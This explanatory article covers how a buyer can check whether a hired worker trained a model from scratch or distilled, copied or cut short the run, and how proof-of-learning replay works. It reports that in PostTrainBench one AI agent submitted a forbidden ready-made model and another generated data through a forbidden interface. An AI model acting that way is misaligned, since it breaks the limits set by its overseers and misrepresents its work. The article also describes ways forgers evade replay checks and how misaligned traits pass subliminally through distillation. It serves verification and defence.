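# How to tell whether a hired worker trained a model from scratch or distilled an existing one

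## What did the buyer pay for, and what might the worker have delivered instead?

Verification of outsourced training means checking whether someone paid to train a machine-learning model did the training that the customer ordered. The customer is the buyer. The worker (many papers say "prover") does the training, and may be a cloud firm, a contractor, a machine in a shared network or an AI agent. The verifier, who may be the buyer or a third party, checks the worker's claim. At the end of the job, the worker hands over a file of numbers. Instead of doing the training the buyer ordered, the worker can produce such a file more cheaply by copying an existing model or training a new one to imitate it.

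A verifier may want to know whether any training took place, or whether the worker did the training that the buyer ordered. People often treat evidence of the first as evidence of the second, and this mistake causes much of the trouble in this subject.

### How a model gets its weights

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Its architecture is fixed and consists of the number of layers, their widths and how they connect. Before training, software sets the weights to random numbers, usually drawn from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. This is called random initialisation, and a model in that state does no better than guessing.

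Training repeats one small operation. The software takes a batch of examples from the training data, runs them through the network and computes the loss, a single number for how far the outputs lie from the right answers. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. So the update moves every weight a little the other way:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t))

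Here W(t) stands for the weights after t updates, ∇L for the gradient of the average loss on the current batch, and η for the learning rate, which scales each update. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.48. Each update is called a step, and the buyer pays mostly for these steps. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) reports image-classification runs that used 50,000 pictures in batches of 128, or about 390 steps per epoch and 78,000 steps over 200 epochs.

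Practitioners save copies of the weights during training, commonly once per epoch, so that they can resume after a crash or pick the best version. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and all the checkpoints in order form the trajectory. A training record consists of the trajectory, the order of the data, the settings and the code. Jia and colleagues proposed using this record as evidence of training, under the name "proof-of-learning".

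Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses no existing model's weights or outputs, unless the contract says otherwise. A warm start begins from the weights of an existing model. This is not dishonest in itself. Jia and colleagues point out that most models begin this way because it gives better results.

### What distillation does

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. An ordinary label on a photograph gives only the correct class, such as "BMW", while a trained classifier assigns a probability to every class. Even the tiny probabilities carry information. For a photograph of a BMW, the classifier may give "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still a far higher one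 than "carrot". A student trained on these probabilities, called soft labels, learns how the teacher generalises as well as the right answers.

Since the interesting probabilities are often too small to affect the loss, Hinton and colleagues flatten them with a "temperature" T. If z_i is the teacher's raw score for class i, the soft label is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 5 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At temperature T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, which give the student little more information than the plain label. At T = 5, they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which give the student more to learn from. The student uses the same temperature during distillation and returns to T = 1 afterwards.

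A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for every possible next token. A worker who has the teacher's weights can train a model to match those probabilities at each position, but one who reaches the teacher only through a paid interface usually gets text without probabilities. The training target is then 1 for the token the teacher produced and 0 for all others, which makes the loss the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Large Language Models*. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning on the teacher's responses as the standard method when only text is available. This makes verification harder because an honest run and a distillation run can have identical training code and loss, and differ only in the source of the text.

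### What the worker might hand over

The possible substitutes, roughly in order of effort:

1. A copy of existing weights. The worker downloads a finished model, or takes one from an earlier job, and delivers it. No training took place for this order, so the whole claim is false.

2. A disguised copy. The worker changes the copy enough that a comparison of files finds no match, for instance by reordering neurons within a layer (which leaves the function as it was), by pruning weights or by a short bout of fine-tuning. When Jia and colleagues played the cheat in one of their own tests, they fine-tuned a finished model for a single epoch. Some gradient steps may be real here. What is false is that they made the model.

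3. A warm start presented as a fresh start. The worker trains in earnest, perhaps for a long time and on the buyer's data, but begins from someone else's weights. The starting point is false, and with it the account of where the model's abilities came from. A bold worker can insist that the starting weights were just a lucky random draw, a defence that Jia and colleagues foresaw.

4. Training cut short. The starting weights and the data are as ordered, and the amount of work is false. The "lazy" trainer described by Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *VERITRAIN*, stops early and invents the missing checkpoints: for each weight it takes the mean and spread of the values so far and draws random numbers to match. Other workers might run every step but skimp on each. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, consider workers who drop part of a batch, reuse stale gradients or compute at lower precision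 than agreed.

5. A real distillation run into the ordered architecture. The weights start out random, the loss falls, and every checkpoint is a genuine product of gradient descent. The false part is the source of the targets: the model learned from a teacher, while the worker says that it learned from the ordered data.

The order is only rough, since a run that stops just short of the agreed length can cost more than a distillation. Showing that no training took place is enough to expose a plain copy, but this test can't catch a distilled model, because the worker did train it.

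### Two kinds of contract

Which of these count as fraud depends on what the buyer ordered. In one kind of contract, the buyer fixes the procedure: the data, the loss and the number of steps. Su and colleagues fully specify such a contract for post-training, which is further training of an existing model for a particular use. Their buyer publishes the initial checkpoint, the dataset, the training policy, the number of steps, the set of weights that may change, and whatever else a third party needs to repeat the run, including the randomness and the numerical settings. Honest runs can differ only by the rounding noise of different hardware. Any other difference is a breach, even if it yields a better model. A warm start is not a breach here, because the contract names the starting checkpoint.

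Cloud training services use contracts of this type. Organisations in healthcare or finance want to adapt open models to their own data but lack the accelerators, so they hire a provider whose work they cannot watch. Zhang and colleagues consider a service that fixes fewer training settings than Su and colleagues do. The user chooses the dataset, the model type and the number of epochs, while the provider keeps the batch size and other settings as a trade secret. Shared training networks also work from a fixed procedure, but they divide it among workers. Each worker gets a few batches, runs some steps and sends back updated weights, so a cheat would fake one update rather than a finished model.

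In the other kind of contract, the buyer asks for a model of a given quality "trained from scratch" and leaves the data, the loss and the length of training to the worker. The worker may then stop training early if the model is good enough. Besides quality, the buyer needs to check the model's origin. One example is South Korea's national foundation-model project, a public competition for state support. The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) that the science ministry wanted models trained end to end from scratch, with self-developed architectures, data and learning processes. The ministry excluded one team over the origin of its weights. Benchmarks made up 40 of the 100 points, and ten outside experts also read the technical reports and training logs. According to Digital Today, the ministry ruled out fine-tuned versions of foreign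 models. It also ruled out frozen weights from an external encoder, which turns images or sound into numbers for the main model.

Those two exclusions concern weights, so neither rules out a student model that starts from random weights and learns from text written by someone else's model. Whether that student's data still count as self-developed is debatable. The question matters in practice because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, model-written text is now central to language-model training. A buyer who objects to distillation should say so in the contract and set a limit on model-written text.

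AI agents that do research tasks usually work under a contract for a result. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, one graphics processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on a benchmark, and forbade them to submit any other model. After several failed attempts at fine-tuning, one agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted a ready-made instruction-tuned model and admitted this in a comment in its script. Another, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted about two and a half hours in that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's interface. Around hour seven, after repeated garbled results, it generated data that way anyway, which was in effect a small distillation run. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's working context by then. If so, a buyer can receive the wrong training from a worker that never planned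 to cheat.

Some agent set-ups require a record of the work as well as a result. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes autoresearch, an open-source project in which an agent improves the training of a randomly initialised language model and is instructed to log every experiment, including failures. A verifier can then examine the log as well as the score.

### Why a good test score does not help

Tests measure a model's behavior, and a copied or distilled model behaves exactly or nearly like its source. In two experiments by Hinton and colleagues, a buyer who judged by test scores would have preferred the distilled model to one of the same size trained normally. In the first, a large network trained on images of handwritten digits made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned from the large network's soft labels. This comparison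 somewhat exaggerates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary small network had none of the usual protections against overfitting and the large one had several. In the second experiment, a fairer comparison on speech recognition, a model with about 85 million weights classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly after normal training and 60.8% when distilled from an average of ten such models.

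It is also not enough to test the model on something found only in the ordered data. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train the student. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and correcting one number, the network's bias against answering "3", raised that to 98.6%. The teacher had been trained on threes, and its soft labels for other digits carried information about them.

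An AI agent can score much higher by submitting an existing model than by training one itself. The best agent that Rank and colleagues tested in early 2026 averaged 23.2% across their benchmarks, while the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the same base models averaged 51.1%. Swapping in the official models would have more than doubled the agent's score. A suspiciously good result is therefore a reason to look closer. Rank and colleagues also had a language model audit the code and data pipelines, and they gave any run it flagged the untrained base model's score.

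### A thief's claim and a worker's claim

Much of the relevant literature deals with a different dispute, in which a developer wants to prove that someone stole or imitated its model. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, treat unauthorised distillation as a threat to model providers, and their test measures how well a suspect model predicts the outputs of one known teacher. *Watermark Basins* (2026) examines whether a provider can show that a suspect model learned from the provider's watermarked model. In both cases the accuser has the teacher. A buyer usually doesn't know which teacher to suspect and had no chance to watermark it. The teacher may also belong to the worker or be an open model that anyone may use, in which case nobody's model has been stolen and the wrong is the worker's false statement to the buyer.

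Jia and colleagues apply one protocol to both situations, but it suits ownership disputes better. Their thief has the finished weights and the training data but not the random choices made during the original run, and needs a record that would pass for the owner's. A hired worker makes those random choices, unless the buyer fixes them first, and can keep a truthful record of a distillation run. That record would help in an ownership dispute, because the protocol supports claims to "any effortful attempt at learning a model". But a buyer needs to connect a distilled model to the model whose answers it was trained on, and Jia and colleagues concede that a record cannot do this.

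The buyer has a large advantage because they can set terms before training begins. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) explains that how much a verifier can check depends on what the trainer discloses. The most open trainers disclose the data, procedure, settings and weights. Others share only the finished weights, or only let the verifier see the model's answers through an interface. A developer who suspects a stranger of distilling its model often has only those answers. A buyer can require the full training record as a condition of signing the contract, and can choose the data and the random seed.

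## What does the worker save by distilling, and what does the buyer lose?

Unlike copying, distillation requires a training run, so it saves the worker money only if that run costs less than the one the buyer ordered. That depends mostly on who has already paid for the teacher.

### The cost of a distillation run

Researchers measure training cost in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A language model with N weights needs roughly 2N operations to process one token, and about three times as many to learn from it. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add the teacher's costs to the student's:

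total ≈ 3·F(N_S)·D_S + F(N_T)·D_S + 3·F(N_T)·D_T

F(N) is the number of operations a model of size N uses per token. N_S and N_T are the sizes of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they learn from, respectively. From left to right, the terms are the operations needed to train the student, to run the teacher to produce the targets, and to train the teacher.

A worker who already has the teacher's outputs on disk pays only to train the student. One who downloads an open model also has to pay to run it, and this costs more than training the student if the teacher has more than three times as many weights as the student. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes most of the cost to the teacher's size and the amount of data. A worker who queries a paid model pays a fee per token instead of the running cost, and that fee normally includes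 the provider's profit.

Saving the teacher's outputs is practical. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the full set of probabilities takes up about 129 kilobytes for each token of text. Busbridge and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens, mixed in some ordinary training on real text, and lost almost no quality. A worker with many customers can therefore run the teacher once and reuse its outputs for every order.

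### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The student models learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers used 697 distillation runs and 73 ordinary training runs to derive a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap. The gap narrows as the student gets more weights and tokens, with diminishing returns. The gap also depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved alone. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which the student can no longer imitate it and gets worse. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only by changing the teacher's loss.

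With equal compute, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the compute stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If the worker has to train a teacher for this one job, ordinary training takes less compute.

Take a student with 546 million weights and a teacher with 1.82 billion, each trained on 20 tokens per weight. That gives the student 10.9 billion tokens. With the published coefficients, ordinary training on that many tokens ends at a loss of 2.51, and distillation at 2.42, which is also what Busbridge and colleagues measured for a pair of these sizes. Ordinary training would need about 26 billion tokens to reach 2.42. The costs of getting there, using the rule of 2N operations per token, are:

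| What the worker pays for | Operations | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.4 × 10^19 | 1 |
| Distillation, teacher's outputs free | 3.6 × 10^19 | 0.4 |
| Distillation, including running the teacher | 7.6 × 10^19 | 0.9 |
| Distillation, including running and training the teacher | 4.7 × 10^20 | 5.6 |

These ratios are rough. A 1% error in the predicted loss would move the 26 billion tokens to anywhere between about 20 and 34 billion, so the worker may save nothing once the compute for running this teacher is counted. With a better choice of teacher, Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distilling a 500-million-weight student takes roughly three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and a 10-billion-weight student roughly half. They label these figures as including the teacher's training, but that contradicts their finding that distillation always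 does worse than ordinary training when the teacher's training is included. The figures probably count only the compute for running an existing teacher.

Distilling loses its advantage once the buyer orders a long enough training run. For the pair in the example, the two formulas give the same loss at very roughly 110 billion tokens, or 200 per weight. A stronger teacher raises that number. A student of this teacher stays above a loss of about 2.27 however long it trains, while ordinary training can approach 2.18. A cheating worker may not care, because the model only has to pass the buyer's acceptance test.

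These results are all for students trained on the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect similar results for students trained on the teacher's text but did not test this.

### Cheap teachers and mixed runs

A worker can benefit from distillation without a famous model to imitate. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, pairing it with 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. Even a teacher of the same size, trained on the same amount of data from a different random seed, improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.5%. The largest accuracy gain, 4.3%, came from a teacher that was also no larger than the student but had trained on six times as much text. Larger teachers with equally long training helped less. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes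 a similar limit on useful teacher strength when the student writes the text and the teacher grades it.

Lu and Liu compare runs with equal numbers of tokens, so their comparison leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. Their largest gain, an 8.9% improvement in how well the student predicted text unlike its training data, came from a teacher with 8 billion weights. Running that teacher takes about one and a half times as much compute as training the student.

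Most of their best runs also took part of the loss from the teacher and part from the real next token. A worker who distils therefore has good reason to use the ordered data too, so proof that the worker used it would not rule out a teacher.

A worker may distill because it can take less skill and time and avoid the trouble of collecting data, even when it hardly changes the amount of compute used. The agent that turned to OpenAI's interface, for example, did so when its own attempts kept failing.

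### What the student fails to learn

A buyer who orders ordinary training expects a model shaped by the ordered data, but a distilled model is shaped by imperfectly imitating another model. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured how often the student's top answer matched the teacher's, and the rate was always below 100%. A student can perform well without matching the teacher on every answer, but a good score reveals little about where the two models differ. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) cites work in which students kept the teacher's accuracy but lost its structured way of reasoning.

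Some abilities transfer better than others. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with 600 million weights closed 58% of the gap to its teacher in summarising articles but only about a third of the gap in classifying them. It also risked inventing details when the source article was short, a weakness that came from the teacher's lineage. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained directly on the teacher's labels for a single task lost more of their general knowledge as the task data grew. Students that also saw the teacher's reasoning regained some of that knowledge. A buyer who tests only the ordered task would miss this loss.

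Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a student can also match its teacher in predicting text yet differ substantially in truthfulness and ethical judgement, partly because the distillation data may contain few relevant examples. The usual remedy is to distil again with better data, which is hard for anyone who lacks the original data. Shubham and colleagues instead adjusted the student towards preferred answers while holding its behaviour steady on a substitute dataset. In students from the GPT-2 family, this improved the ethics measure by 5 to 9% and truthfulness by 2 to 5%, with little loss in text prediction. A buyer can therefore repair some of the damage, but only if they know about it.

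The evidence on how distilled models handle unusual inputs is mixed. *aiXamine* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that some are brittle. A student trained only on the teacher's finished text, and never corrected on text it writes itself, may become so confident in one continuation that a small change in the input flips its answer. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained only on the teacher's most likely token were overconfident, and that longer training made this worse. Students trained on all the probabilities had confidence that matched their accuracy well. Students trained on text from a paid interface probably fall in between, because providers' models usually choose at random among likely tokens. But Lu and Liu's students improved most on unfamiliar kinds of text. These were ordinary documents, such as court rulings and computer code, so the result is weak evidence about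 small, deliberate changes to a prompt.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The experimenters instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before.

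Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained Qwen with LoRA, a method that freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices, whose size is called the rank. Nief and colleagues got the effect for more animals by changing the rank, but found it fragile. With Qwen's usual system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation), the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best rank. When they tested the model without that prompt, the share was 12.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

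Transfer can occur when teacher and student don't share a base model, but it is rarer and much weaker. Cloud and colleagues' original experiments suggested that a shared base was necessary, because they found no transfer between models with independent random starts. According to their theory, if two models begin from the same weights, learning from almost any output of one pulls the other towards it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer without a shared base in Pythia, a family of small open models available with different random starts and data orders. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of runs gave the student a stronger preference than any control run, and the median rise among these was 35 percentage points. When both the start and the data order differed, 19% of runs did so, with a median rise of 0.8 points.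 Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer while training all the weights, which contradicts Nief and colleagues' claim that LoRA is essential.

A shared base model matters less when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that, with this training, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

Distillation can also pass on traits more harmful than a love of bears. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned teacher write number lists, and students trained on them gave malicious answers 29.55% of the time. A penalty during training cut this to 6.45%, but someone has to know which trait to guard against. Testing the finished model for the teacher's known quirks may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026)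 shows that students can also acquire related traits.

The danger to a buyer is probably greatest when the worker secretly starts from the teacher's own base model and fine-tunes it on the teacher's outputs. A student that starts from random weights doesn't share that base, and Tang and colleagues found that models very early in training picked up almost nothing. Such a student still learns the teacher's habits from ordinary text, but anyone with access to that text can at least see them there.

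### Owners, auditors and the next model

The owner of the teacher model may have a legal claim. Commercial providers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and open models often carry licence conditions. The worker broke the terms, but the buyer uses or sells the result. The buyer's liability depends on the terms and the country. Even a buyer who isn't liable may have to withdraw a product or negotiate a licence for a model it thought it owned outright.

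The buyer also gets a false account of how the model was made. If the buyer audits the data specified in the order for bias or private information, the audit misses any that the teacher picked up from other data. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits its teacher's bias even when the distillation data have none.

A buyer who wants to train a larger successor would also budget from the wrong figures. In the worked example, the buyer would believe that 10.9 billion tokens of ordinary training produce a loss of 2.42. Anyone who repeated the run from scratch would end at 2.51 and would need more than twice the data to match the first model.

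### When the model itself is fine

Distillation can still be a good way to build a model. Busbridge and colleagues list Gemma, Minitron and AFM among the model families it has improved. A company that needs a small, fast model for one task may be better off with a distilled one. If the contract requires only a certain level of quality, an openly distilled model that meets it fulfils the contract.

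In that situation the harm lies in the false claim and the price. If the teacher's outputs are free, the worker in the example performs about 43% of the operations ordinary training takes but can bill for all of them, unless a deposit or penalty makes lying too expensive. An honest worker could have offered the same model at a lower price and named the teacher, so the buyer could check the licence and test for the teacher's known faults.

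## How can replaying a training record show that training took place?

Because the buyer sees only the finished weights, a worker can bill for ordinary training and deliver something cheaper. If the worker must hand over a training record too, the buyer can rerun parts of the recorded training and check whether the results match the record. Jia and colleagues built proof-of-learning on this idea, and newer auditing methods still use it.

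An honest worker produces most of the record just by training, which passes through thousands of intermediate sets of weights, and only has to save some of them. Someone who has only a finished model has to invent them. Jia and colleagues therefore set two conditions: checking a record should take no more work than training, and forging one should take at least as much. They argued that their method meets both, but Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later refuted the claim about forgery in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

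### What the worker records

At every step, the worker logs which training examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and values such as the learning rate and the loss. Every k steps, the worker also saves the weights. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, so the worker can't later invent examples that fit the recorded weights.

The worker then encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it and publishes a dated fingerprint of it. This mainly protects honest workers, since nobody else can copy the record and claim to have had it first. It also helps the buyer, because the worker can't change the record after learning which steps the verifier wants to check.

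The weights alone are often not enough to restart training. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, keeps two running averages for each weight. Many training programs also draw random numbers at each step, for instance to crop a picture. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an auditing system for outsourced fine-tuning that saves all of this, along with the position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule. Leaving any of it out can make the replay diverge from the original run. With Adam, a full checkpoint is roughly three times the size of the weights.

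### How the verifier replays it

The verifier in Jia and colleagues' method works through the record as follows:

1. Check that the first recorded weights are random, or that they come with a valid record of their own.
2. In each epoch, measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, and pick the Q largest changes.
3. For each of these stretches, fetch the training examples and compare them with the recorded hashes.
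4. Load the weights recorded at the start of the stretch and run k training steps with the recorded data and settings.
5. Compare the result with the weights recorded at the end of the stretch.

A stretch passes if

d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

W′ stands for the replayed weights, W for the recorded ones, d for a measure of distance, and δ for a threshold that the verifier sets in advance. The distance on the left is the reproduction error. If any stretch fails, the verifier rejects the whole record.

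Jia and colleagues check the largest weight updates in the record. Updates in honest training tend to be small because large ones would overshoot, but a forger who skips work has to make larger changes to reach the final model in fewer steps.

The threshold must be higher than the noise in honest work and far lower than the distance between two unrelated models. The researchers measured that reference distance by training pairs of models with the same data and architecture but different random starts and data orders. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the method, sets the threshold at about one-hundredth of the reference distance. For one of their image classifiers, the reference distance was 71.4 (the square root of the summed squared differences between weights), which gives a threshold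 of about 0.7. Replaying a single training step of that model gave an error of about 0.07.

Measuring the reference distance takes two complete training runs, which few buyers can afford for a job they have outsourced. Jia and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the average size of a few ordinary updates, which takes less computation. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) had the verifier train a reference model and replay parts of that run to see how much noise to expect. Replaying the worker's segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run.

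A strict threshold can also fail honest workers. If each honestly trained stretch passes 99.9% of the time, a record with 200 checked stretches passes only about 82% of the time. A loose threshold lets false work through. Nguyen and colleagues divided the reproduction error by the distance the weights moved during the stretch, so if the worker skipped a stretch and recorded the same weights at both ends, the error was exactly 1. On a small image network, noise from the graphics processor raised some of their thresholds as high as 0.84. In one forged record, a checked stretch passed even though the worker had run only 35 of its 50 steps, because the error was 0.58 and the threshold was 0.65.

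### Why the verifier does not repeat the whole run

It might seem simpler to retrain the model from the recorded start and compare the final weights. This fails even if the worker was honest and the verifier uses the same starting weights, data order and settings. Computers round the results of their calculations, and a graphics processor may add up a long list of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Jia and colleagues therefore add a noise term, z, to the update rule:

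W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t)) + z(t)

The noise from each step affects the starting point of the next. To measure the effect, Jia and colleagues trained two networks for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, learned to sort tiny pictures into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset). The deeper ResNet-50 learned to sort similar pictures into 100 classes (CIFAR-100). The table gives the reproduction errors they measured, as a share of the distance between unrelated models.

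| | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of one step | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Replay of the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Replay of the whole run in deterministic mode | 0.569 | 0.816 |

After a replay of an entire ResNet-20 training run, the honest worker's final weights and the verifier's were almost as far apart as those of two unrelated models. A verifier who compared only the final weights could not have distinguished this worker from one who had made up the record.

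Deterministic mode is a software setting that removes some of the randomness. It reduced the error for ResNet-20 but not for ResNet-50, slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Noise on this scale can be avoided, though. Xia and colleagues have since replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on language models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for replaying in short stretches. Entropy measures the information needed to specify which path training took. If the noise in each step is independent and has the same distribution, every step adds the same amount of entropy, so the total grows in proportion to the number of steps and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. But those paths could still all stay close together.

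Experiments show that a tiny difference between two training runs can lead to different models. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes two runs that differed by a single bit in the starting weights. After one epoch, their accuracies were 25.74% and 25.56%, and by the end the two models were substantially different. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues removed all other randomness and found that changing one weight early in training, but not later, reliably made two otherwise identical runs diverge. Models already trained on other data were far more stable, so repeating a fine-tuning run may work better than repeating a run from scratch, although stability varied a lot between tasks.

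The verifier can replay training in stretches, starting from any full checkpoint, because each training step depends only on the current state. Every stretch begins with the recorded weights, so errors from one stretch don't carry over to the next.

### Did training start from random weights?

Even if every step replays correctly, the first recorded weights may belong to a finished model that the worker downloaded. Fine-tuning that model for one epoch would also produce a valid record. To rule this out, Jia and colleagues test whether the first weights are random.

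They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a set of numbers with the distribution they supposedly came from. For each layer, the verifier computes

D = max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)|

F_n(x) is the share of the layer's weights that are no larger than x, and F(x) is the share expected under the claimed distribution. The test converts the largest gap between the two, D, into a p-value, the probability that weights drawn at random from the claimed distribution would show a gap at least this large. If the p-value for any layer is below a chosen level, such as 0.01, the starting weights fail the test. The worker must choose the distribution from a public list, so they can't make one up to fit a trained model.

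The test is very sensitive. ResNet-20 failed it after an average of seven updates, when it classified 10.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. ResNet-50 failed after a single update. A worker therefore can't pass off a finished model, or a pruned copy of one, as a lucky random draw.

The test can also reject honest workers. ResNet-20 has about 20 layers of weights, and each has a 1% chance of failing at the 0.01 level even if its weights are random, so there is about an 18% chance that at least one layer will fail in an honest worker's starting weights. Jia and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of tests only if the layers do not start independently, but the correction is needed either way. A common correction divides the level by the number of layers, which here gives 0.0005.

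Anyone can generate random numbers, so passing this test means little unless the replay connects those numbers to the delivered model. The verifier has to check that each stretch of training begins where the last one ended, and that the final checkpoint is the file the buyer received. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their protocol leaves this out, so a worker could record one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the final checkpoint's hash with the delivered file's hash would detect this substitution.

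A warm start fails the randomness test, so the worker also needs a record showing how the starting weights were produced. If that earlier run was also a warm start, it needs an earlier record too, and so on back to random weights. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. A verifier who has already checked one of these records can look up the result instead of checking the record again.

The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of its records' chances of passing. If each record passes 95% of the time, a chain of ten passes about 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method for long chains. A worker who starts from a downloaded model also depends on the model's developer having kept and shared a record. A buyer who names the starting checkpoint in the contract can avoid the problem by comparing the first recorded weights with that file. The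 comparison doesn't show how the starting model was made, but such a contract doesn't require that.

### What does checking cost?

The number of steps between checkpoints affects how much storage is needed, how much work the verifier does and how much training data the verifier sees. The table shows these effects for the ResNet-20 run if the verifier checks one stretch in each epoch. The storage figures assume about 270,000 weights at four bytes each and leave out the rest of the training state.

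| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps replayed | Training pictures the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.26% | 40% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 7 GB | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% | 100% |

Jia and colleagues note that many practitioners already save one checkpoint per epoch, and that this keeps the reproduction error well below that of a whole-run replay. This schedule needs no extra storage, but it leaves only one stretch per epoch, so checking the largest stretch in each epoch means redoing all of the training. A verifier can skip some epochs to save work but may miss the false step. Longer stretches also accumulate more noise, so they need a looser threshold.

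The researchers halved the storage by saving each weight in two bytes instead of four, with little added error. Still, each checkpoint of a language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so a thousand take up 14 terabytes, not counting Adam's running averages. *Training Witnesses* describes the time it takes to produce evidence at each step as the method's main drawback. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making the method practical for the largest models as an unsolved problem.

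A worker can save space by keeping only the checkpoints that the verifier will ask for. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the worker combines the hashes of all checkpoints from an epoch into one fingerprint and publishes it. The verifier then picks stretches at random, and the worker keeps their checkpoints and deletes the rest. For a network with 500,000 weights, storing every checkpoint would have taken up to 3.8 gigabytes. Deleting checkpoints during training cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 across their models. However, a worker who knows the total number of checks can tell when the verifier has picked the last stretch, and can then fake the rest of the run without risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every stretch the same independent chance of a check, so that the worker can't use earlier picks to predict later ones.

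*Verde* (2025) describes a different saving, for disputes between workers who have run the same job. The workers compare a small number of checkpoints, find the first one that differs, and rerun only the stretch leading up to it, with more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step. With 100 checkpoints in each round, they rerun about 1% of the training, but still need a few terabytes of storage.

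Replay also requires the verifier to have the data. For a public dataset, the worker can simply list which examples were in each batch. For private data, the worker can publish hashes first and reveal only the examples used in the checked steps. Even then, the verifier may see much of the dataset. With Q checked stretches of k steps in each epoch of S steps, the expected share of the data revealed over E epochs is

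1 − (1 − Q·k/S)^E

In the ResNet-20 run, checking one step per epoch requires replaying only 200 of 78,000 steps but reveals about 20,000 of the 50,000 pictures. The share of pictures revealed is so high because the run goes through the same pictures 200 times. If training goes through the data only once, as is common for large language models, the share of data revealed equals the share of steps checked.

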